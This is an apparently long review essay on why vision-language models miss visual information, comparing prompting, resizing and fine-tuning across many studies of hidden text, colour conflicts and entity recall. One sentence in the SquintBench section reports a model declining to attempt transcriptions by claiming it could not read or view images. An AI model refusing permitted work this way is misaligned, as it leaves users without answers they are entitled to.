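|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4.3% | 14.6% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Low-level matching | 49.4% | 50.0% | 36.4% | 12.1% |
| Semantic correspondence | 33.7% | 39.3% | 39.1% | 7.8% |
| Object affordance | 52.1% | 59.3% | 39.1% | 19.0% |
| Art style | 25.9% | 47.4% | 11.8% | 7.1% |
| 3D object awareness | 38.6% | 16.1% | 10.5% | 6.9% |

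Training the language model removed most of the imbalance on every task except depth, which had hardly any to begin with. Fu and colleagues write that training the projector did little, but it more than halved the imbalance on art style and 3D object awareness. Training the encoder made the imbalance worse on five of the six tasks. A model that guessed evenly would also score close to zero, so a drop in imbalance doesn't show that the answers were right.

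After the language model was fine-tuned on the matching tasks, its attention maps showed more attention to the marked points and their letters, most visibly in layers 4 to 6. Training the encoder or the projector did not consistently increase this attention. A learned prefix would struggle to produce the same increase, because it can't give a layer new rules for matching one piece of content with another.

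### Is readable information the same as an ability?

The readouts had a much easier task than the VLMs. For the matching tasks, Fu and colleagues gave the readout the coordinates of the five marked points. The VLM had to find the small circles marking those points in pictures only 224 pixels high, read the letter beside each one, work out which vectors to compare, compare them and reply with a letter. The researchers had also chosen a suitable comparison for each task, such as texture statistics for art style. So the 81.9% on low-level matching shows that the encoder's vectors are good enough for matching when researchers supply the points' locations and choose how to compare the vectors.

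The readouts don't test whether the vectors preserve the letters. If the vectors lost the letters, a language model could answer correctly only by luck. Such loss is unlikely to explain wrong answers in general, because fine-tuning improved the language model while the encoder stayed frozen.

The depth result is harder to interpret. The added network learned from a separate set of indoor scenes with measured depths, so part of the 88.7% may come from that training. The network also used four layers spread through the encoder, whereas a projector normally receives the output of only one, so some of the information it used may never have reached the language model. The layer-by-layer test could have settled whether it did, but that test didn't include depth.

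Improving a model by fine-tuning one part also doesn't prove that the fault was in that part. It shows that 5,000 examples were enough for the language model to learn to make better use of the vectors it received. This is good evidence that the vectors contained useful information, but weaker evidence that the model could already do the task before fine-tuning.

### Could better prompt tuning have closed the gap?

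The comparison between soft prompts and fine-tuning was uneven. The soft prompts were trained on a fifth as many examples and had at most 40,960 trained values, about 400 times fewer than fine-tuning had. They also started from random numbers, which the experiments on visual prompts and object detection showed can be a poor choice.

Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding on Request*, got much more from a single learned vector. They gave VLMs an image and a conflicting caption, such as a purple frog captioned as green, and asked them to answer according to one or the other. They also tested whether the answer followed the image when the image changed. If the frog became orange, a model passed only if it answered purple before the change and orange after it.

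The experiments tested both an ordinary soft prompt and a normal sentence containing a made-up word with a learned vector. Both kinds of vector started from the vector of an existing word. The table gives averages for requests to use the image, across three models with 2 to 4 billion weights and four image sets.

| Method | Answer matches the image | Answer also follows a change to the image |
|---|---|---|
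| No request | 39.8% | 20.8% |
| Written instruction | 55.5% | 36.7% |
| Soft prompt, one vector | 74.2% | 63.0% |
| Learned word, one vector | 80.0% | 66.4% |
| LoRA | 91.1% | 80.0% |

The soft prompt closed about half of the accuracy gap between the written instruction and LoRA, and the learned word closed about two thirds. Both used thousands of times fewer trained values than LoRA. LoRA's lead shrank further on colours, shapes and objects held out of training, where the learned word followed 65.7% of changes and LoRA followed 70.6%.

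In one of the twelve combinations of model and picture set, the failure of a single method would have been misleading. Gemma-3-4B scored 5.0% on a set of altered everyday scenes with the soft prompt, but 60.7% with the learned word and 94.3% with LoRA.

Still, these tasks require less of the model than Fu and colleagues' did, because it has to choose between two answers and can usually read either one without trouble. When Dassen and colleagues moved to frames from news videos, where the evidence may fill only a small part of the picture, even learned words made of five vectors did poorly. With its learned word, Qwen3.5-4B's answers followed 20.2% of changes to the image, below the 25% expected from two independent guesses. Cropping the frame to the relevant region raised this to 48.6%. Cropping also raised the LoRA result from 37.6% to 59.5%, so the model tuned with LoRA had trouble finding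 the evidence too.

Better soft prompts would therefore probably have narrowed the gap that Fu and colleagues measured, and their test is too limited to rule out prompting. Such prompts seem much less likely to close the gap on the matching tasks, because a model prompted to rely on the image must still find the marked points and compare them.

### A blue banana and the answer "yellow"

In the six vision tasks, the only expectation that could compete with the image was a preference for certain letters. A picture of a blue banana creates a stronger conflict, because a model's training data will have described or shown nearly all bananas as yellow. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studied ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion weights, using pictures of 493 recoloured objects from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025).

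The models usually got the colour right, scoring the colour in the image above the object's usual colour at the last layer in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. For each object, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then measured how far the model's internal vectors for the recoloured picture were from those for the ordinary one. The average distance when the model answered correctly was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average when it answered wrongly. Linear probes were also about equally confident in both groups. They concluded that the models had encoded "blue" just as well when they answered "yellow" as when they answered "blue".

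This is probably right for many of the errors, but the measurements don't quite establish it. The vectors can differ because a banana looks odd, without encoding that it is blue. The paper acknowledges that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

It also reports that a model's success rate correlates much more with the gap between the final scores for the two colours (0.85 across seven models) than with how strongly the model encodes the difference (0.20). The first correlation is nearly true by definition, because the higher score determines the answer.

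Nooralahzadeh and colleagues obtained causal evidence through activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. They ran each model on the picture of the yellow banana and saved its vectors at one layer. They then ran it on the picture of the blue banana and replaced the vectors at that layer with the saved ones. In nine models, this switched 60% to 84% of answers from the altered colour to the usual one. Replacing only the vectors at image positions had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only those at text positions switched at most 2% of answers.

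So at that layer, the answer depends on the image vectors. But the procedure is much like swapping the photograph halfway through the network, so it's unsurprising that the answer changes. This explains the model's correct answers but not its errors. A better test would take a case where the model wrongly answers "yellow" and find a change that makes it answer "blue" without adding information about the image.

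Their attempt to correct the errors comes closer to this. They took the average difference between the vectors for recoloured and ordinary pictures and added it to the model's vectors at an early layer. This method and a more selective version raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models. Even in InternVL2, which improved most, only 14 of about 48 errors disappeared, and 3 new ones appeared. The added vector also strengthens the signal that something in the picture is unusual, so the small gain could mean that the original signal was sometimes too weak after all.

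### Instructions to use or ignore the image

If a model has both the answer shown in the image and the answer from common knowledge available, a written instruction should be enough to select one. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge about colour, number, size, weight or surroundings. One picture shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The model gets the same question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. It passes if it prefers "desert" the first time and "cityscape" the second.

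Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, and a model that gives the same answer regardless of the instruction would never pass. The next table shows averages across six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

| Method | Follows the image when told to | Gives the usual answer when told to ignore the image | Does both on the same picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% |
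| Steering vector, no instructions | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, with instructions | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% |

The models followed the instructions much better when a sentence replaced the picture. When told to rely on a sentence, such as one stating that the tower stands in a desert, they did so 73.9% of the time, and they passed the paired test on 43.4% of items. They were about as good at ignoring a sentence as at ignoring an image. Li and colleagues point out that the comparison favors text because the sentence states the answer outright.

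Fine-tuning used only 1,136 examples about surroundings and similar features, but it also improved control over colour, so the models had learned something more general than the answers to one kind of question. Li and colleagues then used the fine-tuned models to find a steering vector, which is a learned direction in the model's internal vectors. They set the original models' position along this direction to one value for "use the image" and another for "use the usual answer". This produced about three fifths of the gain from fine-tuning without changing any weights, whereas a random direction scored 5.9%. The original models evidently already had much of what they needed to switch between the two answers, but written instructions didn't reliably make them switch.

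Count and weight improved least. With written instructions, the models passed the paired test on 2.8% of the count pictures and 0.5% of the weight pictures. Fine-tuning raised the count score somewhat and barely changed the weight score. Yet the information about number seemed to be present. Li and colleagues trained a separate network, using only ordinary photographs, to redraw pictures from the image vectors in a frozen VLM's last layer. Given vectors for animals with the wrong number of legs, it redrew them with that wrong number in 93% to 98% of cases. The three VLMs tested this way had scored close to zero on questions about the same animals.

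They take this as proof that the models encode the evidence but fail to use it. But a network can redraw a five-legged dog by putting a leg wherever the vectors indicate one, without representing the number five. People counted the legs afterwards by looking at the redrawn picture. As with the marked points in the matching tasks, the model has the raw material for the answer but may lack a step needed to reach it. An appendix to the paper comes close to this view, suggesting that the tasks differ in how accessible the visual evidence is, not in how the model makes its final choice. The test also required an immediate answer, so it doesn't show whether prompting the models to count step by step would have helped.

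### Different models fail in different ways

These studies support Fu and colleagues' conclusions that a wrong answer doesn't imply missing visual information, and that training the weights usually improves the use of that information more than prompting does. But models don't always favour language over the image. *Pixels Versus Priors* found that VLMs often reported the colour in an altered picture even when the question asked about the object in general. When Dassen and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B without any request, it followed the image in 70% of conflicts on one set of pictures and 16% on another. A prompt or a weight change that always favoured the image would fix some of these errors and cause others.

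Some evidence suggests that the conflict is resolved in a small part of the network. Li and colleagues traced it to a limited band of layers in each model, at a depth that varied with the model's design. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues traced it to a small set of attention heads and could steer the answer by intervening on them.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between model families. The researchers altered classic visual illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong. For example, two circles that look different but are the same size in the original might actually differ in size in the altered version. A model was scored as correct only if it answered both "are they the same?" and "are they different?" correctly.

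GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. When Sun and colleagues removed the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion, the same alterations lowered its score from 96.6% to 52.2%. The drop was about twice as large with the illusion present, which suggests GPT-5 was largely repeating a memorised answer. But it also had trouble seeing the change, since its score fell 44 points even without the illusion. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy depended on how strong the alteration was, which Sun and colleagues interpret as competition between perception and memory.

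The Qwen2.5-VL models showed the opposite pattern to GPT-5, losing less accuracy on the illusions than on the plain versions. Sun and colleagues attribute this to limits in visual processing. Language may be part of the problem for the smallest model, because it gave the same answer to opposite questions 47% of the time. Li and colleagues found that this model preserved the number of an animal's legs, but an extra leg is much easier to encode than a slight difference in length or angle. Such fine details may be lost before they reach the language model.

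## What helps when the visual encoder misses the detail?

Training the language model helped most on Fu and colleagues' tasks, where the encoder's vectors already contained what the answer needed. On pictures that hide a word in their texture, the same kind of training does nothing, while training the encoder nearly solves the task. Despite these results, a frozen model can evidently read such letters, because simply shrinking the picture often lets it read the hidden word. It lacks a way to pick the letters out at full size.

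### The Turing Eye Test

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built the Turing Eye Test from images that are easy to judge by eye but hard to describe in words. It has four parts:

- 150 scenes whose objects form the letters of a word, which appears when the picture is small and dissolves into detail when it is large
- 150 images of characters twisted in three dimensions, like the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots
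- 150 plates like those used to test for colour blindness, where dots of one colour form a character among dots of similar colours
- 40 images that each fuse the Chinese characters of a phrase into a single shape

Gao and colleagues tested fifteen VLMs, including OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. On the first attempt, every model scored zero on the first three parts, and the best score on the fused characters was 2.5%. They then gave each model 32 attempts per image and counted an image as solved if any attempt was correct, but no score exceeded 5%. When asked for the word hidden in a picture of a castle, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no writing and answered "castle".

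Three worked examples in the prompt barely helped the three models that received them, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the fused characters. It went from one correct image to three on the first attempt, and from two to eight with 32 attempts. Unlike the hidden words and coloured dots, the fused characters spell set phrases, such as wishes for a happy marriage, so a model that recognises a few parts may be able to guess the rest.

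Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL, a model with about 7 billion weights. The table gives its accuracy on the first attempt.

| Part trained | Hidden text | Distorted characters | Colour-blindness plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Projector only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Encoder and projector | 82.0% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
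| All parts | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

The contrast in the table does seem to come from the tasks rather than from a problem with how the language model was trained. When the same setups were used on three ordinary datasets (book covers, geometry problems and arrangements of simple solids), the training error fell about equally whichever part was trained.

The gains did not carry over to held-out tasks with different visual styles. Gao and colleagues suspect that the encoder had memorised patterns specific to each task. They give no scores for the held-out tasks, so it is hard to tell whether transfer was weak or failed completely.

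### Can reasoning recover what the encoder lost?

Gao and colleagues argue that no amount of reasoning in text can repair these failures, because the reasoning starts only after the encoder has finished. As with CLIP, if the encoder gives two pictures the same vectors, the model can't tell them apart.

They also give a bound on the error:

$$\|\hat{y}-y\| \;\le\; L\,(\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}+\varepsilon_{\text{proj}})$$

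Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ is the right one. The encoding gap, $\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}$, is the distance between the encoder's vectors and ideal vectors for the task. The projection gap, $\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}$, is the part of the encoder's output that cannot be reconstructed from the projector's output. The constant $L$ limits how fast the right answer can change as the vectors change.

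This is an upper bound, so the error could still be zero. Gao and colleagues try to show that some error is unavoidable by assuming that the projector moves the vectors for pictures with the same meaning but different geometry close together. But moving vectors closer together doesn't necessarily lose information. For example, multiplying every vector by 0.001 brings them all a thousand times closer and loses nothing, since the next layer can multiply them by 1,000. Information is lost only if vectors become identical, or so close that rounding errors hide the difference, and Gao and colleagues don't measure whether that happens with their test images.

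The paper's fine-tuning results are also evidence against blaming the projector. Training only the encoder let the model read 86.7% of the hidden words with its original projector and language model, while training only the projector achieved nothing. So the encoder had either lost the letters or represented them in a form that the later parts couldn't learn to use, but the table doesn't show which.

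### Shrinking the picture

A year earlier, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) had reported a much simpler remedy in *SemVink*. They tested eleven VLMs on HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated scenes, half hiding a word and half hiding an object. Asked directly, no model found more than 5.4% of either. A follow-up question that named the answer, such as whether the picture contained the silhouette of a cat, raised the best score to only 10.7%. Instructions to zoom or adjust the contrast made almost no difference, and neither did worked examples that included shrunken pictures.

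They then shrank the pictures from between 512 and 1,440 pixels to between 32 and 128. Without any training, each model's accuracy rose to between 91% and 100%. The abstract reports accuracy above 99%, but only five of the eleven models averaged that high. Gao and colleagues also found that accuracy on their hidden words rose as the pictures got smaller.

A program computes the small picture from the large one, so the small one can't contain anything new. If a frozen model reads the word in the small one, then its encoder can already represent those letters and its language model can already name them. With the large picture, the model failed to ignore the fine texture, so the coarse shapes didn't stand out.

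The information-loss argument still holds, but only for one picture encoded in one way. If the encoder fails to represent the word at full size, the language model can't recover it, but a different version of the picture produces different vectors. So the zero scores in the Turing Eye Test don't show that a model needs new weights to read hidden text, much less a new architecture.

Shrinking is neither prompting nor fine-tuning, because it changes the image but not the question or the weights. A text prompt could cause it only indirectly, by telling a model with image-editing tools to shrink the image and look again. Gao and colleagues don't count tools as a solution, since the model would still reason only in text about what the tools return. That objection matters less if the goal is only to read the word.

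### Why a smaller picture is easier to read

Li, Cai and Wang think that repetition in large pictures obscures the hidden content. They counted about 1,000 near-identical image vectors for a full-size picture and about 10 for a shrunken one. But in many models a smaller picture produces fewer vectors overall, so the number of near-identical ones would fall anyway.

One of their results suggests that the number of vectors isn't the main cause. LLaVA-1.5 turns every picture into the same number of vectors, so shrinking a picture beforehand blurs it without reducing the count. Shrinking the pictures still raised LLaVA-1.5's scores from zero to 91% on words and 98% on objects.

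*When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the possible causes separately. Its main dataset, SquintBench, contains 1,076 images from a content-moderation system, many of them profile pictures with advertising hidden in the scene. Transcriptions are scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit for those that are nearly right. Six people who transcribed the images scored 98.6, while Qwen3.5-9B, a VLM with about 9 billion weights, scored about 26.

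Blurring the images enough to remove fine texture, without changing the number of vectors, raised the model's score to 39.3. Reducing the input to 64 vectors without blurring gave 29.2, and doing both gave 67.0. Raising the contrast didn't help. Fine texture is therefore a major cause of the failure. The number of vectors may matter too, but Peng and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two effects, because using fewer vectors also removes some texture.

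Gao and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they shrank their hidden-text pictures and then enlarged them again, which doesn't fit well with this, since that process also removes fine texture. The two teams used different images and models, and nobody has tested whether the images or the models explain the different results.

For other pictures, zooming in helps. *SEE* (2026) tested frozen VLMs on V*Bench, a set of questions about small details in large photographs. When asked to draw a box around the relevant object, the models located it on 20 of the 41 questions they had answered wrongly. The prompt brought out knowledge of where to look, and enlarging that region gives the encoder a closer view. Zooming was more likely to correct the answer when the box was more accurate.

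Sending more pixels can also hurt performance. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) asked models to find symbols in the same drawings at 1,600 pixels and at full resolution. At full resolution, the share of symbols found was 16 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 and 18 lower for GPT-5.6, and hardly changed for Gemini 3.8. A score at one image size is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, as is a score under one prompt.

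### What the frozen encoder still contains

Peng and colleagues also trained linear probes on the encoder of Qwen3.5-9B, using generated pictures with and without hidden text. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detecting whether a picture contained hidden text, but only 0.72 at identifying which of ten Chinese characters it contained and 0.61 at identifying Latin letters. So the encoder represents the presence of hidden text clearly but the identity of the characters weakly.

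These figures may understate how much detail the encoder captures, because each probe received the average of all the image vectors. Averaging discards position, and a letter's shape depends on where its strokes are. Averaging only the patches on the character's strokes raised the score from 0.72 to 0.77, but choosing those patches already requires knowing the shape. Probes placed after the step that merges patches for the language model scored almost the same as those before it, which is more evidence that little of this information is lost before it reaches the language model.

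Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, had more success with a frozen CLIP encoder. They trained small modules on its output to distinguish pictures that hide hateful words or symbols from pictures that hide harmless digits. Accuracy was 79.5% with the original pictures alone, against 50% for guessing, and 93.2% with seven versions of each picture, including a blurred one and one reduced to outlines. Telling hateful content from digits is easier than identifying the specific word or symbol, but the 79.5% result shows that the encoder retains some of the hidden content even when the picture is full size.

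### How models from 2026 score

Peng and colleagues retested the 56 hidden-word pictures in HC-Bench on newer models, using the originals, copies at an eighth of the width and height, and copies of 40 by 40 pixels.

| Model | Original | One eighth | 40 by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.4% | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4% | 33.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
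| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.8% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8% | 26.8% | 19.6% |

At full size, then, these models do no better than those of 2025. Shrinking the pictures helped all five, but far less than in Li, Cai and Wang's experiment. Two people who were allowed to squint read only 35.7% of the words on average, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to human level on the smaller pictures.

The cause of the large gap between the two experiments is unknown. Peng and colleagues used two fixed sizes instead of a range, and scoring may also have differed. Li, Cai and Wang describe a procedure in which a model that fails the direct question is asked a second question that names the answer. They don't report testing whether models also accept false answers. If they used this procedure for the shrunken pictures, some of the successes could be cases where the model only agreed with the answer it was given.

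Chen and Soydaner also found that the same VLM did substantially better on HC-Bench with their filtered versions of each picture than with a shrunken copy. Newer models show an effect in the same direction as Li, Cai and Wang's result, but it may not be as large.

SquintBench reports similar results. On the original images, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. Shrinking the images to 40 by 40 pixels raised Gemini's score to 44.9 and Qwen3.5-9B's to 68.6, but lowered Claude's and GPT-6 Astra's. In more than half of its failures on the original images, GPT-6 Astra replied that it couldn't read the text or view the image, so its score may partly reflect a tendency not to attempt an answer.

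Reading hidden text at full size was therefore still unsolved for these models in October 2026. Models released since then may do better. For distorted characters and colour-blindness plates, the published scores only cover models up to 2025, so they don't show what current models can do.

### Training on the smaller picture's behalf

Since a smaller picture helps, Peng and colleagues tried to train Qwen3.5-9B to read the original, larger picture equally well. They used two copies of the model. A frozen teacher received the original picture, the shrunken one and the correct transcription. A student received only the original and wrote an answer, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each step of that answer.

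The student reached 88.6 on SquintBench, while the untrained model scored 26.5 with the original picture and 59.0 with both pictures. Training only the language model in the same way gave 29.3, and training only the encoder gave 71.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct transcriptions gave similar results, with 27.3 when the encoder was frozen and 72.5 when it was trained. These results, from a newer model and real images, confirm Gao and colleagues' main finding.

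It also casts doubt on their view that such gains don't transfer. The student trained on fewer than 2,300 generated pictures with hidden text, along with ordinary reading and question-answering tasks, yet it could read images that people had made to evade moderation. Its score on HC-Bench rose from 1.8% to 44.6%, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because the benchmark's pictures come from the same kind of image generator as the training pictures.

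Training lowered the student's score for reading documents from 95.9 to 93.0, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 64.7. Training made no significant difference when Peng and colleagues hid text so faintly that the strokes had mostly disappeared, because neither training nor resizing can recover letters that are barely in the image.

### Two more fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning was much less successful in *HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on colour-blindness plates that each show two characters. People read 99.4% of the two-digit numbers and 93.3% of the plates that mix letters and digits. GPT-4.1, the best of nine VLMs, read 33.6% of the numbers and 3.0% of the mixed plates. Giving the smaller GPT-4.1 mini five worked examples lowered its score on numbers from 19% to 6%. Shrinking the plates from 900 to 300 pixels raised GPT-4.1's score from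 34% to 49%, but did not help the models that had scored near zero.

Grover and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-3-4B on 500 plates. The model still read none of the test plates, and its accuracy on the same characters in plain white on black fell from 80% to 0%. It had learned to reply with two characters but not to read them from the picture. Grover and colleagues suggest that the architecture is the cause, because ResNet-50, an older image classifier, read 94.5% of the mixed plates after training on 2,000 examples.

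In *The Percept-V Challenge*, Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM far more successfully. Percept-V has 6,000 drawings of simple shapes and 30 kinds of question, such as counting circles, sorting lines by length or finding a way through a maze. The best of eight models, Gemma-4-31B, scored 66.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 18.1% before the researchers trained it on 60,000 new drawings.

| Part trained | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
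|---|---|---|
| Projector only | 49.2% | 25.3% |
| Encoder only | 68.7% | 75.8% |
| Language model only | 75.2% | 82.6% |
| Encoder and language model | 83.4% | 84.2% |

Training the visual encoder and the language model together raised the score by more than 65 points. Training either one alone produced most of that gain, so the table isn't evidence that a single part was at fault.

Little of the gain transferred to CV-Bench, which tests similar basic skills on real images. The model scored 73.9% there before training and 74.8% after LoRA on both parts. Ghosh and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting, but full fine-tuning of the language model alone lowered the CV-Bench score by 15 points.

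Prompting and resizing didn't help on Percept-V. One worked example lowered the scores of all four commercial models tested, and three examples lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from about 52% to 21.5%. The scores fell because the models mixed up details of the examples with those of the new drawing. Halving the size of the drawings lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 14 points, and doubling it raised the score by less than one point.

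### Why the results disagree

Training only the language model raised Percept-V scores to 75% or more but left scores on hidden text at zero. Model size can't explain the difference, because both experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The best-supported explanation is that the tasks differ. Gao and colleagues varied the task under one training setup and found that the encoder mattered far more on their own test than on ordinary datasets. Peng and colleagues found the same dependence on the encoder with different hidden text.

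A difference between the tasks may explain this. The shapes in Percept-V are plain and separate, and the problems get harder as the number of shapes grows. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 29.8% on the smaller problems and 6.4% on the larger ones. A language model can learn to go through many visible objects more carefully, but it has little information about hidden text until the encoder represents the letters better. This is an interpretation, since Ghosh and colleagues didn't probe the encoder.

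The failure on HueManity is more likely due to too little training than to the architecture. Gao and colleagues' model, which also has a visual encoder, a projector and a language model, read 87% of similar plates after encoder training. HueManity's mixed plates use 58 characters, so 500 plates show each character about 17 times on average. Gemma went through its plates only three times, for a total of 1,500 presentations, while ResNet-50 had 60,000.

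Nobody has tested this by varying the amount of data while keeping the model and the task the same. Gemma-3-4B is also smaller than the models that succeeded, and Grover and colleagues didn't compare training different parts of it. Small size alone probably doesn't prevent success, because Peng and colleagues raised Ministral 3-3B from 6.9 to 48.1 on SquintBench with ordinary fine-tuning. Their teacher-and-student method raised the same model to only 12.5, apparently because the teacher often ignored the correct transcription it was given.

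## Why can a model recognise something and still get a fact about it wrong?

A VLM may correctly identify the actor in a photograph and still give a wrong answer to "Where is this actor from?" To answer, the model has to identify the person and then recall a fact about them, and some models can do each step separately but not both at once. Asking such a model to name the person before answering often helps, even though the prompt gives it no new information. This is the clearest known case of a prompt surfacing knowledge in a frozen VLM.

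### The same question with a picture or a name

In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built PopVQA, a set of pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos with factual questions about them. They asked each VLM to name what each picture showed and kept only the entities it named correctly. Then they asked each question about these entities twice, once using the entity's name, as in "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?", and once replacing the name with "the subject of this image".

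| Model | Entities named correctly | Accuracy with the picture | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

All the models did worse with the picture, although they could name everything in the test. When asked for someone's spouse, parent or child, the models often gave the name of the person in the picture, as if they had stopped after identifying that person. Occasionally the picture helped, as when a French national team shirt indicated an athlete's language.

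Ashok and colleagues found a larger gap in seven VLMs, which averaged 84.7% accuracy when given the name and 42.1% when given the picture. Part of the difference arises because they kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, which favours the name. Still, the models solved 98.7% of simple sums such as 5 + 17, but only 31.3% when one of the numbers was a picture of a handwritten digit that they could identify.

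In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 VLMs, also only on entities that each model had identified. Eleven did worse with a picture than the original language model did with the name. For VLMs trained on images from the start, the comparison was with the same model given text. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 28% with pictures, against 44% with names, and GPT-4o scored 73% against 77%. Two Gemma 3 models showed no difference, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with pictures. Visual training had changed the language model inside the LLaVA models, so they may also have lost some facts. But Cohen and colleagues tested the same VLM with pictures and with names, so lost facts can't explain the gaps in their study.

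### Recognition that comes too late

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the gap to where in the network language models retrieve facts. When a question contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", early feed-forward layers at those positions retrieve facts about the glacier, and later layers use them to produce the answer. When the glacier appears only in a picture, the early layers receive image vectors instead. In LLaVA models, these vectors barely resemble word vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.08. The model identifies the glacier only in the middle layers, too late for the early layers to retrieve facts about it.

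The idea comes from research on two-step questions in text, such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?" *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that language models generally resolved the first step in later layers when they answered incorrectly than when they answered correctly.

Venhoff and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five VLMs. They estimated how much each layer contributed to correct answers by adding noise to the name or the image and tracing the effect. In the language models, early layers at the name and later layers at the end of the input both mattered. In three LLaVA models, only the later layers mattered. Both sets of layers mattered in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no accuracy with pictures.

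Venhoff and colleagues got matching results from linear probes trained to identify which of 50 kinds of thing a picture showed, using the vectors at the question's positions. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle layers, while in Gemma and Qwen they did well throughout. GPT-4.1 had written the questions to suit each kind of thing, so the wording may have helped the probes, but it would have done so in all five models.

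Cohen and colleagues found similar timing by replacing one entity's image vectors with another's partway through LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers. In a test that mixed people, places, paintings and logos, the model named the new entity every time when the swap was at layer 14 or earlier. It mostly named the original entity only when the swap was at about layer 20 or later. The positions that produce the answer therefore get the entity's identity mainly in the second half of the network.

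Attempts to repair the process give weaker support for late recognition as the cause. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the original language model had answered correctly and the VLM had not. They copied the outputs of the language model's early feed-forward layers, computed from the entity's name, into the VLM. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. But the copied outputs may already have contained the missing fact. The result therefore shows that the VLM could use a fact once another model had retrieved it, but not that late recognition had kept the VLM from retrieving it. The comparison with random positions also favoured the method, because it chose the position that moved the VLM's prediction furthest towards the language model's.

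Back-patching is a cleaner test because it uses only the VLM's own vectors. It copies image vectors from later layers into earlier ones, so the early layers can process an entity the model has already recognised. In the LLaVA models, it corrected only 13% of the answers. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) reports better results on a different set of visual tasks. After a search for the best layers to copy between, back-patching added 4.6 points and closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text.

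Late recognition is probably only part of the problem. In the two LLaVA-MORE models, Cohen and colleagues found entities that the model could still name when its image vectors stopped changing after the first few layers. If late recognition caused the whole gap, using a picture should lower accuracy less for these entities, but it lowered it slightly more. With the CLIP encoder, the loss was 18.2 points for entities identified early and 15.4 for the rest, and with SigLIP it was 18.3 and 17.0. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is present early at the image positions but doesn't reach the question's positions in time. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), which studied language models, also concluded that the order of layers can't fully explain two-step recall, because context from earlier tokens guides it too.

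### Naming the entity first

If a VLM writes "Perito Moreno Glacier" before it answers, those words become part of its input. They pass through every layer, starting with the first, so the early layers can retrieve facts about the glacier as they would for any text. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by prompting the model to describe the image briefly, identify the entity and summarise background knowledge about it before answering. For comparison, they gave the language models the entity's name and prompted them to summarise background knowledge before answering.

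| Model | Picture, direct answer | Picture, identify first | Name, direct answer | Name, background first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19% | 18% | 30% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28% | 37% | 44% | 45% |
| Pixtral-12B | 36% | 48% | 41% | 45% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 56% | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% | 43% | 30% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 79% | 77% | 79% |

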